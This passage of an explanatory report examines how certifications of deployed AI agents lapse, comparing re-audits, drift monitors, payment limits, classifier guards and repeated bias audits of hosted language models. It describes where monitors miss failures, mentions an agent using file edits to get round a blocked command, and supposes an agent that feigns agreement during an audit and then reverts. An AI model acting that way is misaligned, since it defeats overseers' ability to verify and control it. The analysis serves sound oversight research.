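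Many monitors used in practice need no labels and compare incoming data with a reference sample. In *When Drift Detectors cry Wolf*, Singh (2026) tested five of them on a standard census dataset over 30 simulated days without drift. The population stability index, which is common in credit scoring, raised an alarm on all 30 days with daily batches of 50 records, on 29 days with batches of 100, and on fewer than two days on average with batches of 200. Another detector, maximum mean discrepancy, raised few false alarms but detected almost none of the shifts Singh then introduced. The test used one small dataset and shifted a single variable, so the detectors may rank differently on other systems.

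Even an error-free input monitor would measure changes in the requests, not whether the agent fails. If the provider switches the refund agent to another model, customers keep sending the same kinds of request, so the monitor detects no change no matter how many undeserved claims the agent now pays. When claims about presents arrive in December, the monitor raises an alarm even if the agent handles them well.

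Software can replace some labels with a score for how suspicious an output looks. *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (2026) applies change detection within a single answer, where the change is the moment a language model begins to make things up. A detector that learned its score from data was two to three times faster than a conventional CUSUM at the same rate of false alarms, but its delay was still about ten times the theoretical minimum. When false alarms are kept low, such a monitor catches most onsets only later in the text, if at all.

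### Continuity

No test of behaviour can prove that the system in use is the one the assessor tested, because two different models can both pass the same 299 trials. An assessor with access to the weights can compare them with a stored copy. For an open-weight model on the retailer's own machines, this would show whether the weights are the same, at least on the audit date. With a rented model, the assessor has only the model's behaviour and the provider's word to rely on. Even identical results from two audits don't rule out that the provider switched to another model and back in between.

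A re-audit does not restore continuity once it has broken. The assessor tests the agent running now, so the new certification gives customers a valid statement about that agent. The retailer can't use it to show that the old statement held until the re-audit.

A drift monitor detects a change in the model only through its effect on the failure rate. It would never raise an alarm about a successor model with the same failure rate, although that model could behave differently on requests that nobody has made yet. The absence of an alarm is therefore weak evidence that the model is unchanged. It makes a large change in the failure rate unlikely if that change happened long enough ago for the labels to have arrived, but it does not rule out small or recent changes.

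A per-interaction check provides no continuity, because the €100 limit works the same way whichever model initiates the payment. This is also its strength, because the limit still holds after an unnoticed change. To establish continuity, the retailer needs control of the model or reliable information from whoever controls it, whether the retailer audits on a schedule or checks continuously.

### Independent judgement

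Scheduled re-audits can provide independent judgement if an outsider carries them out. Continuous checks tend to stay in-house because labelling 20 decisions every day requires permanent access to order records and returned parcels, which the retailer's own employees already have.

Whoever labels the decisions strongly influences the result. Suppose the refund agent's error rate has risen to 4.6%, and the retailer's staff excuse one wrong decision in three as a reasonable mistake. The monitor then records an error rate just under 3.1%, at which its score no longer tends to rise. The average delay grows from about 465 labels to about 2,400, even though the threshold is unchanged and each excuse may look defensible on its own.

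An outsider could verify the monitor instead of running it. Srivastava separates the independence of the people who produce evidence from the assurance that a control works. His scale for controls rises from those that exist only on paper to those whose measured effectiveness an independent party has verified. An assessor who relabels a random sample of the retailer's decisions would discover the excused errors. This brings independent judgement back into continuous checking, but only when the assessor draws a sample.

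### Permission to rely

If the retailer's bank treats every refund as possibly uncertified, it has to examine refunds itself or pay someone else to do so. More checking can make the bank safer, but it cannot let the bank rely on the certification again, because the certification was supposed to spare the bank that work.

A re-audit does renew the permission, but with less certainty than a certificate suggests. If lapses occur once a year on average and quarterly audits catch every one, the certification is true about 88% of the time. Customers who rely on it throughout the quarter accept that it is false the other 12% of the time, usually without knowing the figure.

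Defenders of continuous checking can reply that people seldom care about the certification for its own sake. They want protection from harm, and a check can limit harm even when nobody knows how the agent behaves. Srivastava's formula for expected loss makes the argument precise:

expected loss = chance of a failure × chance that the failure causes harm × average severity of that harm

The certification bounded the first factor, but after an unnoticed lapse that factor could be anything up to 1. A check outside the model acts on the other two. Suppose the payment system rejects any refund above €100 and stops paying after €2,000 in a day. Improper refunds then cannot exceed €2,000 a day, whichever model the provider is serving and whatever text a customer has planted in the delivery comments. This bound doesn't require labels, a random sample or an assumption of continuity, but the daily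 cap also blocks genuine refunds on busy days.

Such a limit caps the total loss, but it doesn't establish whether a vase arrived broken or protect a customer whose valid claim the agent refuses. In his rules for restricted operation, Srivastava similarly says that limiting how many people a system reaches reduces the scale of a harm but doesn't prevent it from happening to the people the system still reaches.

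Checks that work by detection, such as a classifier that looks for suspicious claims, offer a weaker guarantee, and its strength is easy to overstate. In an example Srivastava invented, 12 of 40 failures cause harm without a control and 1 of 80 with it. The plain ratio of these rates gives a 96% reduction in harm, but the tests support a reduction of only 59% if the assessor divides the upper confidence limit with the control by the lower limit without it. Adding another classifier may not help much. If one misses 10% of bad claims and another misses 20%, both miss 2% when their errors are independent. Without evidence of independence, the guaranteed limit is 10%, the same as for the stronger classifier alone.

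The reply succeeds for harms that a simple limit can contain. In those cases it restores a form of permission to rely, because the bank has to trust only the payment limit, not the agent. The retailer controls the limit's code, and an assessor can read all of it. Its certification should also lapse less often than that of a rented language model. This permission is narrower than the original because it covers the most the agent can pay out, not the quality of its decisions.

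### Whether audit dates should be predictable

The audit schedule can affect the chance of a lapse, which the analysis so far has ignored. A retailer that knows the assessor will return on 1 March may review every edit to the agent's instructions in February and few of them in April. Varas, Marinovic and Skrzypacz (2020), in *Random Inspections and Periodic Reviews*, call such preparation "window dressing" and work out when an inspector should set the dates in advance.

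In the model, a firm sells a product whose quality is either high or low. Shocks arrive at a rate λ, and each one sets the quality afresh. The firm's effort raises the chance that the new quality is high, but even full effort doesn't guarantee it. The public can't observe effort, and it learns the quality only when an inspector visits and publishes the finding. Each visit is costly to the inspector. The firm's income is proportional to its reputation, which is the public's estimate of the chance that quality is high. Per unit of time, full effort costs the firm *k* times the maximum possible effort. The firm discounts future income at a rate *r*.

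Good work today improves the firm's reputation only if the quality lasts until the next inspection. If *W* is the wait until then, Varas and colleagues prove that the firm keeps up full effort if and only if, at every moment,

expected value of exp(−(*r* + λ)*W*) ≥ *k*(*r* + λ)/λ

With fixed dates, this condition is hardest to meet just after a visit, when the wait for the next one is longest. The inspector has to make the interval short enough to motivate the firm even then, which makes the incentive stronger than necessary for the rest of the interval. With random visits at a constant rate, the expected wait is the same every day, so the inspector can motivate the firm without ever making the incentive stronger than necessary.

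Random visits can sustain full effort with less than half as many inspections as fixed visits. In an example from Varas and colleagues, *r* = 0.1, λ = 1 and *k* = 0.2. With time measured in years, their formulas allow at most 16.5 months between fixed visits, while random visits can be 39 months apart on average.

Random dates have a disadvantage too, since a visit soon after the last one teaches the inspector almost nothing when quality has had little time to change. An inspector who wants the information itself, for instance to direct customers away from bad products, does better to wait until the old result has become uncertain. Varas and colleagues show that the best policy is purely random when incentives are the only concern. When the inspector also values the information, fixed dates are best if inspections or effort are cheap, and some randomness helps if either is expensive. The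 best policy may combine the two by giving each firm a fixed period without inspections, then visiting some firms at once and putting the others into a pool for random visits.

Their assumptions limit how far this applies to AI systems. Inspections in the model reveal quality perfectly, which 299 trials do not. The firm is penalised only through its reputation, and Varas and colleagues expect that fines would strengthen the case for fixed dates. Most importantly, the firm's effort has to affect quality. Unpredictable audits would give the retailer a reason to be careful all year with its own edits to the agent, but it can't prevent its provider from changing a safety filter. For lapses the retailer can't prevent, an audit serves mainly to inform, which favours fixed dates. A certified agent exposed to both kinds of lapse would suit the combined policy, which guarantees a period without audits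 and then makes them random.

Other models vary these conditions. In *Should the Timing of Inspections be Predictable?*, Ball and Knoepfle (2023) study an employer who dismisses a worker if an inspection reveals shirking. They find that periodic inspections are best if the worker's effort mainly speeds up a breakthrough, and random ones are best if it mainly delays a breakdown. Keeping a certified agent within its bound resembles delaying a breakdown. In *Optimal Monitoring Schedule in Dynamic Contracts*, harmful events are visible, and the best schedule depends on when earlier ones occurred. Under such a schedule, a retailer whose improper refunds come to light would face audits timed by when those refunds occurred rather than by the calendar.

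Random inspection also requires an assessor who keeps to the plan, and Varas and colleagues assume a binding commitment to do so. Without one, an assessor who expects the retailer to behave well is tempted to skip the visit to save its cost. Outsiders can tell when an assessor misses a fixed date, but they can't easily tell a skipped random audit from one that was never due. In *Relational enforcement*, Wagner and Knoepfle (2021) find that an inspector can achieve the highest possible compliance with predictable, periodic inspections. The inspector suspends these inspections while the firm reports that it is not complying, so the firm can disclose a lapse before the next visit.

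Continuous checking shortens the wait almost to zero, which gives the strongest possible incentive under the condition of Varas and colleagues. Wong (2022), in *Dynamic Monitoring Design*, nevertheless finds that an employer free to design the monitoring would choose rare, informative signals at random times and, when it wants lasting effort, would dismiss the worker immediately after bad news. For the refund agent, the incentive also depends on who sees the result. If the retailer runs the monitor and keeps the alarms private, a lapse does not hurt its reputation, and in this model constant monitoring motivates it no more than no monitoring.

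## Simulations and laboratory measurements

An audit that finds a lapse does not repair the system. In a simulation reported in *Verifiable Semantics for Agent-to-Agent Communication*, Schoenegger, Carlson and colleagues (2026) let a certification lapse, re-audited it, and only then tried a repair. Research on per-interaction checks has instead mostly measured how long a check takes and how often it is wrong.

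### Re-auditing a shared vocabulary

Schoenegger and colleagues certify that two AI agents use a word the same way. Suppose one of the retailer's agents sorts claims and another pays them. If the sorting agent counts a scratched box as "damaged" and the paying agent does not, they can treat customers inconsistently even when both follow the same written policy.

To certify a term, the assessor presents both agents with the same events and asks whether the term applies. Each agent answers yes, no or neutral, and a public ledger records the answers so that outsiders can repeat the calculation. An event counts as a comparison if both agents answer yes or no, and as a contradiction if those answers differ. From *c* contradictions in *k* comparisons, the assessor calculates an upper bound on the true contradiction rate, known as the Wilson bound:

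*u* = [*c* + *z*²/2 + *z*√(*c*(1 − *c*/*k*) + *z*²/4)] / (*k* + *z*²)

Here *z* is 1.645 for 95% confidence. The term passes if *u* is at most a chosen ceiling and both agents gave a yes or no answer often enough. In the simulations the ceiling was 5%, and both agents had to answer yes or no in at least 10% of the events on which either did. A term with no contradictions then needs 52 comparisons to pass, and a term with one needs 87. The Wilson bound is approximate and slightly lenient here, since an exact bound would require 59 comparisons with no contradictions.

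The simulated agents shared six colour words. Each run had 1,000 events, 400 for audits and 600 for measuring the results. Random noise reversed 1% of each agent's yes-or-no answers, so even agents with identical rules contradicted each other about 2% of the time.

| Difference between the agents | Disagreement, all terms | Disagreement, certified terms only | Terms certified, out of six |
|---|---|---|---|
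| Noise only | 2.1% | 2.1% | 3.8 |
| Different rules for some terms | 7.4% | 2.1% | 2.6 |
| Random rules | 40.7% | 1.8% | 0.2 |

Restricting the agents to certified terms kept disagreement near the noise level but removed much of their vocabulary. With random rules, no term passed in 95 of 100 runs. Even agents with identical rules lost an average of 2.2 of their six terms, because noise and small samples made it hard to prove that a term stayed below the ceiling.

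The drift experiment ran for 50 epochs, or rounds. At epoch 10, Schoenegger and colleagues changed how one agent used a term. When they left the certifications alone, disagreement on certified terms rose from 2.2% to 4.6%. When they re-audited each certified term on fresh events and withdrew those that failed, disagreement returned to about 2%, but the certified vocabulary shrank from 4.4 terms to 3.5.

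The 4.6% is an average across terms, but the certified ceiling of 5% applies to each term separately. If the agents used all certified terms about equally often, the drifted term must have had a contradiction rate of roughly 13% to raise the average that far. A drift monitor that tracked only average disagreement, with an alarm at 5%, would have missed this lapse. The retailer could similarly miss errors confined to claims about presents if it monitored only the refund agent's overall error rate.

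The re-audit restored the bound only by having the two agents stop using the drifted term for decisions that required agreement. They still understood the term differently, and their disagreement across the full vocabulary stayed high. For the refund agent, the equivalent would be a new certification that excludes claims about presents. That certification would be true, but employees would have to decide those claims, and customers with a damaged present could no longer rely on the agent. The inspection model leaves out this loss of service because it assumes a full repair after each audit.

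Schoenegger and colleagues tested the repair separately and call it *renegotiation*. One agent adopts the other's meaning of the term, and the term returns to the vocabulary if it passes a new audit. This raised the certified vocabulary to 4.0 terms, recovering a little over half of the loss, and disagreement across the full vocabulary also fell. The agent with more yes and no answers on record sets the meaning, which favours the established usage even though it need not be correct. If the established agent wrongly counts a scratched box as damaged goods, the other will learn to do the same, and both will pass the audit because it certifies agreement rather than correctness.

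In a separate test, Schoenegger and colleagues trained two versions of a small open-weight language model, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, to moderate content by somewhat different standards. The vocabulary was "harmful", "misleading", "sensitive", "spam", "benign" and "escalate". With a ceiling of 6%, only "benign" and "sensitive" were certified. Disagreement was 5.3% with all six terms and 2.6% with the two certified ones. Because the test used 50 events, the 2.6% figure is based on at most 100 comparisons and a handful of contradictions. Using only the certified terms also means that the moderators can't use the word "harmful" in any decision that requires agreement. The test did not include drift, so the evidence on re-auditing comes only from the simulated agents.

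The method covers two agents at a time and certifies single words, so two agents might agree on "high" and on "risk" but not on "high-risk". It also assumes that agents answer honestly during an audit. An agent could feign agreement and then revert to its own meaning, though Schoenegger and colleagues thought the systems of the time probably could not do this. For more capable agents, they suggested random audit dates and test events that the agents have not seen before. They expected fast-changing systems to need more frequent re-audits but did not compare intervals.

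### How long a check takes and what it guarantees

A per-interaction check can take less than a microsecond or more than half a second, and slower checks do not always guarantee more. *CAGE* (Delattre, Wang and Cao, 2026) reports timings for several kinds of check on one machine. The checks run after a tool returns a record and before the agent acts on it.

The record may contain small errors. In one example from Delattre and colleagues, an agent is about to approve a transaction with a recorded risk score of 0.46. The score is labelled as coming from a credit check, which has a limit of 0.60, but it may come from a sanctions screen, which has a limit of 0.52. The true score may also be up to 0.10 higher. Either error alone would leave the transaction within its limit, but together they could put the score at 0.56, above the limit of 0.52. They therefore test every combination of one wrong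 label and a small numerical error, and send the decision to a person if any combination breaks the policy.

| Type of check | Time per decision | What an approval guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| Simple rule, applied to the record as received | 0.004 ms | The action is allowed if the record is correct |
| Exact check of a policy written as code | under 0.001 ms | The action is allowed for every record within the declared error |
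| Learned classifier with limited sensitivity to its inputs | 7.8 ms | The classifier would approve every record within the declared error, but it may have learned the policy wrongly |
| Learned classifier, averaged over random variations of the record | 10 to 46 ms | The averaged classifier would approve every such record, with a small chance of error in each decision |

The fastest check therefore gives the strongest guarantee, but it works only for policies that consist of simple numerical limits, such as the refund agent's €100 limit. It can't enforce "Pay only if the goods arrived damaged", because no field in the order record shows whether they did. The check took under a microsecond for a single compiled threshold and about 39 microseconds in a more general version written in Python.

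When nobody can write the policy as code, a classifier has to learn it from examples, and the guarantee then covers the classifier's consistency instead of its correctness. In one test on card-payment records, 8.2% of the approvals by the classifier with limited sensitivity could have broken the actual policy within the declared error. The averaged classifier is also allowed a 0.1% chance of error per decision, so after 1,000 decisions the method no longer guarantees that all of them were sound.

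These guarantees require more spending on employees' time than on computing. On ordinary card-payment records, the exact check approved 57% of decisions and left 43% to people. On server-monitoring data it left 54%, and in other settings the learned classifiers left 86% to 98%. If the refund agent sent 43% of its million yearly interactions to employees, at the $5 per case assumed earlier, the retailer would pay about $2.2 million a year, more than the $1.6 million of harm that a permanently lapsed agent would do.

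The guarantee also depends on fresh data. In the card-payment records, scores drifted beyond the declared error after about ten seconds. The rate of wrong approvals rose from 1.8% when records could be a minute old to 7.1% when they could be 120 days old. The certified decisions were still correct for the error Delattre and colleagues had declared, but the actual error had grown.

### Checks that read language

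A check on what a customer writes or an agent replies has to interpret text. Searching for fixed patterns is fast. *Autonomous Topology Mutation* (2026) reports about a quarter of a millisecond for a filter of this type, measured with a stand-in for the language model. But such a filter finds only the patterns that someone has listed.

Classifiers built on language models can recognise a harmful request in unfamiliar wording, but they take longer. In *RealGuard* (2026), direct classification took 29 milliseconds with a one-billion-parameter model and 68 milliseconds with an eight-billion-parameter model. Adding a readable explanation, which an outside assessor could later inspect, took another 218 to 245 milliseconds. *StepGuard* (2026) describes a guard that examines each step an agent takes. It needed 600 milliseconds per call and about four calls per task, adding up to 2.5 seconds, or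 7% of the total task time. All of these classifiers have error rates measured on test sets, but none can guarantee that a particular decision is right.

The relative delay varies even more. *Benchmarking Jailbreak Guardrails for Embodied Agents* (2026) compared guards for agents that act in a physical environment. Harmless tasks took 20 times as long with the slowest guard as with no guard, and 9% less time with the fastest, perhaps because the tasks it refused ended early.

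The computing needed to check a model's interactions has fallen quickly for developers that control the model. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), a paper on Google's models, estimates that checking every interaction with a second model of similar ability could double the computing required. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) introduced smaller classifiers for Anthropic's models. These classifiers refused 0.38% of production traffic and added an estimated 23% to the computing required, based on 1,000 randomly chosen conversations.

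A year later, *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reduced both figures with a two-stage check. The first stage is a *probe*, a very small model that reads the guarded model's internal calculations. The guarded model performs these anyway, so the probe adds almost no computation. The probe passed about 5.5% of traffic to a larger classifier, and the whole system needed 3.5% of the computing power of its predecessor. If that predecessor also added 23%, the new system adds less than 1%. In a month-long trial on production traffic, the system flagged 0.05% of queries for refusal, including queries that deserved it, so the false refusal rate was lower.

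The retailer could not copy this result, because running a probe requires access to a model's internal calculations, which a business that rents the model normally lacks. The classifiers also screen for requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, which seldom resemble ordinary traffic, whereas an undeserved refund claim may look exactly like an honest one.

The changes that make a certification lapse can also make a probe, the cheapest check, unreliable. The Gemini paper found that probes trained on short inputs failed on long ones, so a probe can stop working when customers start to send longer messages. A new model performs different internal calculations, so the provider would normally have to retrain the probe for it.

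### False refusals and misses

A stricter check catches more harmful requests but also refuses more legitimate ones. *Do You Really Need a GPU to Guard Your LLM?* (2025) compared two classifiers on the same set of prompts. DeBERTa missed 39% of the attacks. Granite Guardian missed 4.8% but refused 64.5% of the harmless prompts.

Some false refusals come from single words. According to *COGNIT-Guard* (2026), a classifier without special training refused 85 of 238 harmless questions that contained sensitive terms. One such question was whether posting radical slogans on foreign platforms is a crime. A customer reporting that kitchen knives arrived broken could be refused for the same reason. In the tests with embodied agents, guards wrongly stopped between 3% and 27% of harmless tasks. The agent completed 62% of these tasks without a guard and 45% with the guard that raised the most false alarms.

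Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives the most detailed figures for a deployed product. Claude Code is an agent that writes software and runs commands on a programmer's computer. In auto mode, a classifier, rather than the programmer, decides whether a command may run. Its first stage quickly allows or blocks the command, erring towards blocking. A second stage reviews only the blocked commands and reasons before deciding.

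| | Harmless actions blocked (10,000 real cases) | Unauthorised actions missed (52 real cases) | Attempts to leak data missed (1,000 artificial cases) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second stage removes nearly all of the false refusals but more than doubles the misses. Anthropic reports that in most of the misses it examined, the classifier identified the action as dangerous but wrongly classed it as authorised by the user. For example, a user might have asked the agent to "clean up" some work without authorising it to overwrite the project's history. The 17% miss rate is imprecise because dangerous actions in real sessions are rare, and with 52 cases the 95% interval runs from about 9% to 30%.

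Even a low rate of false refusals adds up over a long session. At 0.4% per action, a session of 26 actions has a 10% chance of at least one false refusal. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) reports that one team at the software company Gusto found a refusal in roughly 10% of its sessions, though some of those refusals were presumably justified. A refusal does little harm in Claude Code because the agent can try another approach, but a customer whose refund is refused may have no alternative.

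Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* describes a study in which 1,053 paid testers each received one clearly dangerous command among their permission requests. Claude Code's auto mode blocked 89% of these commands, while the testers rejected 13.6%. The testers had less reason to be careful because they were not working on their own projects. However, Anthropic had also found that users approve 93% of permission requests in normal use. Employees who confirm every action may therefore add little protection to a system whose certification has lapsed.

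Auto mode did much worse in an outside test. Delattre and colleagues cite a study by Ji, Li and colleagues that used 128 deliberately ambiguous prompts about managing software systems. In that study, 81% of the dangerous actions went through, partly because the classifier never examined some of them. Auto mode allows file edits inside the user's project without a check, and an agent can sometimes use an edit to achieve the same effect as a blocked command.

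The cost model for the refund agent assumed that a check wrongly flags 1% of interactions and lets 20% of the harm through. Anthropic's own figures are close, at 0.4% and 17%, but the other tests show that a check can do much worse on different inputs. Most of the published figures come from preprints or developers that tested their own products. They also describe a check at one point in time, so they do not show how its error rates change once the system around it drifts.

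### Audits and checks on one system

None of these studies compares scheduled re-audits with continuous checks on the same system. Schoenegger and colleagues did not include a per-interaction check, and the classifier studies did not include scheduled audits.

Delattre and colleagues came closest, by using later audits to monitor a check. They deliberately worsened a learned classifier for card payments. People learned the correct answers for past approvals after an hour, a day or a week, and a monitor compared recent error rates with earlier ones. A large change in the data triggered the alarm in every run at 15 of the 18 combinations of delay, sample size and alarm threshold, about as soon as the answers arrived. This prevented over 90% of the wrong approvals that would otherwise have followed. When the classifier had become somewhat too permissive, the monitor detected the change in only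 33% to 67% of runs, and only at its more sensitive threshold.

The same study also tested a rule that limits the error rate over the classifier's whole life. After the error rate jumped from 2% to 12%, this rule needed 9,881 further audited decisions to stop the classifier, because the long record of good decisions diluted the new errors. A CUSUM monitor designed for the same jump would need about 96, according to the cautious formula. An assessor who pools this year's audit results with those of earlier years would face the same kind of delay as the whole-life rule.

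The vocabulary simulation could be used to compare re-audits with continuous checking directly. Both agents could judge each event before acting on it and stop only when their answers differ. With a contradiction rate of about 13%, they could keep using the drifted term in roughly 87% of comparisons, whereas the re-audit withdrew it entirely. However, they would have to query a second agent every time, and the difference in meaning would remain until someone repaired it.

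## Repeated audits of language models in service

The provider of a hosted language model decides when the model changes, whereas in a simulation the researcher decides. An outsider can only repeat an earlier test and compare the results. Researchers have done this with language models since 2023 and have found large changes, but they have seldom been able to say what caused them.

### Early evidence of drift

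Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023), in *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, gave the same tasks to the March and June 2023 versions of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. GPT-4's accuracy at telling prime numbers from composite ones fell from 84% in March to 51% in June, about the level of guessing, while GPT-3.5 became much better at the same task. GPT-4 improved on questions that require combining several facts, but it answered fewer sensitive questions and made more formatting mistakes in code. An assessor who repeated only one of these tests could have been misled about the others.

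Part of any difference between two tests is noise. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) reports that Chen, Zaharia and Zou also measured how often the same version gave a different answer when asked again, and found rates of 2.8% and 7.0%. GPT-4's fall of 33 percentage points is far larger. Later studies also reported changes, but the 2026 paper objects that none of those it reviews states the smallest change it could detect. In one of them, Kirgis and colleagues tested ChatGPT-5 twice under the same alias, two months apart, and found that the balance of harmful to helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed.

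Repeating a test does not always reveal a change. Facchini cites a study of 18 biases in managerial decisions, in which an early and a late version of GPT-3.5 gave largely consistent answers.

### The same audit on three dates

Facchini ran the most extensive of these repeated audits. A language model played a venture capitalist, who received a short start-up pitch with a profile of the founder and decided whether to invest and how many euros. Within each pitch, only the founder's name, pronouns and university varied. Each of the 36 names signalled a gender and one of six origins. The university was either an elite one (Harvard, Oxford or Tsinghua) or a less prestigious one in the same country (Utah, Sussex or the Harbin Institute of Technology). Facchini sent each of the 216 combinations of name and university to the model 25 times, for a total of 5,400 calls per model and pitch. The three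 rounds, in September 2025, September 2026 and October 2026, took 248,400 calls in total to models from five providers.

The first round covered four models. A year later, only one was still available in the same way.

| Model audited on 14 September 2025 | What happened to it |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1, on the platform Together AI | Together AI withdrew it from the access route used for the audit on 14 May 2026 |
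| Mistral Large (version 2411) | Mistral retired it on 31 May 2026 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | Google shut it down on 1 June 2026 |
| GPT-4.1 | OpenAI still served it in September 2026 and set its shutdown for 14 January 2027 |

A yearly re-audit would have come three and a half to four months too late for three of the four, yet New York City, for example, accepts a bias audit of a hiring tool for up to a year. Some results went out of date sooner. The September 2026 result for Gemini 3.7 Flash applied to that identifier for only 24 days, until Google redirected it to Gemini 3.8 Flash.

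GPT-4.1 allowed a direct comparison because it funded every founder in both years, so any bias shows only in the amounts. Founders from elite universities received €16,950 more on average in 2025 and €12,966 more in 2026. Facchini divides this gap by the standard deviation of the amounts to get Cohen's *d*, for which 0.2 is conventionally considered small. By this measure, the premium fell from 0.47 (95% interval 0.42 to 0.52) to 0.37 (0.32 to 0.42), about four fifths of its original size, and was 0.38 five weeks later. The prompt files from the two years are byte-for-byte identical, so the wording cannot explain the difference between them.

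Other effects changed more. Founders with French names had an advantage of 0.30 over those with White American names in 2025 and none in 2026. The penalty for studying at a Chinese university instead of an American one shrank from 0.24 to 0.10, and the penalty for a British university shrank from 0.14 to 0.03.

The evidence for a change is strong for the overall pattern but weak for each single effect. A joint test of all nine measured effects gives *p* = 0.005, so differences this large would turn up about once in 200 comparisons if nothing had changed. The fall in the elite premium is statistically significant if each call counts as a separate observation. If the sample is instead the 36 names, which is the appropriate test for generalising to other founders, neither this fall nor any other single change is significant after correction for testing nine effects. However, this stricter test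 could reliably detect only a change of about 0.18 or more in the elite premium, and the measured change was 0.10, so the data do not establish whether the premium fell or stayed the same.

They also do not identify a cause. Either version drift or product drift could explain the change, because the 2025 responses include no record of which model produced them and OpenAI's usage history no longer goes back that far.

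Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 changed more in five weeks than GPT-4.1 did in a year. It gave elite founders a premium of €36,709 in September 2026 and about €71,000 in October, although every response carried the same model name. The standardised premium rose less, from 0.71 to 0.88, because the amounts had also become more spread out. The standardised premium of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol halved over the same weeks, from 0.34 to 0.17. However, it had already moved from 0.27 to 0.42 between the two halves of the September run, so Facchini treats the model as unstable rather than drifting.

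Because the study retested each model only once, it can't show whether Claude's change was a lasting step or ordinary variation. An assessor would have the same doubt after any single re-audit. Running the test twice within a few days at certification would help by showing how much results vary when the system has had little time to change.

### Whether an old result describes the successor

When a provider withdraws a model, the deployer usually moves to its successor. Facchini compared the four original models with the successors their providers offered and found a different pattern of biases in all four pairs. In three pairs, the original and successor were tested a year apart, so the effect of changing models can't be separated from the effect of the time between tests. The OpenAI models were tested on the same day. The successor's elite premium was €12,021 larger than the original's,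 but the difference was not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests.

The clearest change was in DeepSeek's models. The original model funded founders with elite degrees 7 percentage points more often than other founders, and gave those it funded €30,435 more than other funded founders. Its successor funded them 33 points more often but gave them only €9,403 more. An assessor who re-audited only the amounts given to funded founders would have recorded a smaller bias, although the total advantage of an elite degree had more than doubled. Facchini cites a precedent from ride-sharing platforms, where Mejia and Parker no longer found discrimination at the request stage after the platforms changed what drivers could see of a request, but found it in cancellations after drivers had accepted.

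For Mistral, the result of a re-audit depends on the unit of measurement. The elite premium rose from 0.23 to 0.51 in standardised terms (*d*), while the gap in euros went from €24,084 to €19,691, a change too small to distinguish from noise. The two measures differ because the successor's amounts varied much less from founder to founder. If a certification capped the premium at a *d* of 0.30, the old model would pass and the new one would fail, but a cap of €22,000 on the average gap would reverse those results. A re-audit can be compared with the first audit only if the certification requirement specifies details such as the unit.

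### A bias that persists while its evidence expires

Each run of the baseline pitch tested one model on one date, and elite founders received more in all 16 runs. Facchini develops a theory of *evidence anchoring* from this contrast between a stable bias and unstable models. In this theory, how long an audit result can serve as evidence depends on whether the measured property belongs to one model or a whole class of models, and on whether the accountable organisation controls changes to the model.

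If many models share a bias, perhaps because they all learned from records of past investments, it remains when any one of them is replaced. The audit result applies to a single model, so it expires when the provider changes or withdraws that model. The deployer is then accountable for a system it does not control, and its evidence may concern a model that no longer exists. Facchini proposes that assessors could test a property across a provider's successive models, or that providers could be required to keep versions stable and name the version in every response.

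The first remedy can warn of a problem but doesn't put an upper bound on its size. Suppose an assessor finds that language models tend to believe customers who sound upset. The retailer should then expect the same of the refund agent's next model, but it wouldn't know whether that model pays fewer than 1 in 100 improper requests. In the venture audit, the premium on the baseline pitch always had the same sign, but its size ranged from 0.17 to 0.88.

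The 16 positive results are also weaker evidence for the theory than they seem, because Facchini chose the elite premium partly for being large and present in all models, and formed the theory after the first two rounds. Facchini fixed the predicted direction in advance only for the last round, which added five pitches from other industries, such as bookkeeping software and a physiotherapy app. The premium was statistically significant in 33 of the 36 combinations of model and pitch. All three exceptions came from GPT-5.6 Sol, which showed no premium for a climate-technology start-up. The bias is therefore widespread, but the prediction that it would appear in every combination failed.

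The premium varied more between pitches than over a year. For each model except GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest premium across pitches was 1.6 to 2.7 times the smallest, whereas GPT-4.1's premium shrank by only a fifth in twelve months. An audit that uses one pitch may therefore be a poor guide to the premium for other start-ups, even on the day the audit is finished. However, every model was tested on the pitches in the same order, so some of this variation could reflect changes over the two days of testing.

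Whether evidence has expired also depends on what it was meant to prove. GPT-4.1 would have failed in both years under a cap of 0.20 on the elite premium and passed in both under a cap of 0.60. If the assessor compares the whole interval with the cap, the verdict would have changed between the two years only for a cap between 0.32 and 0.52. A certification that a system meets a requirement can therefore remain valid after the exact measurement behind it is out of date if the margin is wide, though only a new test can confirm that the system still meets the requirement.

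The theory has had only one test so far, by a single author on an artificial task. It predicts that evidence lasts longer when the accountable organisation hosts the model itself, but the study included no such case. Facchini claims only that the elite premium is measurable, not that it is unfair, so the study can't show how long evidence about a prohibited form of discrimination would last.

### How much notice providers give

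A deployer can plan a new audit if the provider announces a model's withdrawal early enough. Facchini compared the notice providers promise for generally available models with the notice they gave for the audited ones.

| Provider | Promised minimum | Notice given |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Six months | Three months for GPT-4.1 |
| Mistral | Six months | Three months for Mistral Large |
| Anthropic | 60 days | No retirement among the audited models |
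| Together AI | Two to three weeks, or three days for a redirect | A removal date for DeepSeek-V3.1, with no notice period on record |
| Google | None | Three and a half months for Gemini 2.0 Flash |

OpenAI and Mistral both gave half the notice they had promised. OpenAI's policy allows shorter notice for safety or compliance reasons, but the company did not say whether either applied. The promises appear in documentation that providers can edit at any time. None of the contracts guarantees a stable model, though they typically let the customer leave if the service changes. Facchini was the only person who coded these documents, with help from a language model, and covered only public terms. Large customers may have negotiated better ones.

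Three months' notice is just enough for a quarterly schedule, because at least one audit then falls between the announcement and the shutdown, and the assessor can use it to test the successor. With a yearly schedule, the chance that an audit falls in that period is one in four. Three days' notice of a redirect is too short for any practical schedule, which is one reason Facchini prefers change-triggered re-audits. None of these notice periods covers version drift.

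### Faulty updates in the developers' own words

The repeated audits compare two or three dates and do not show what happened in between. Developers have occasionally published day-by-day accounts of changes that went wrong.

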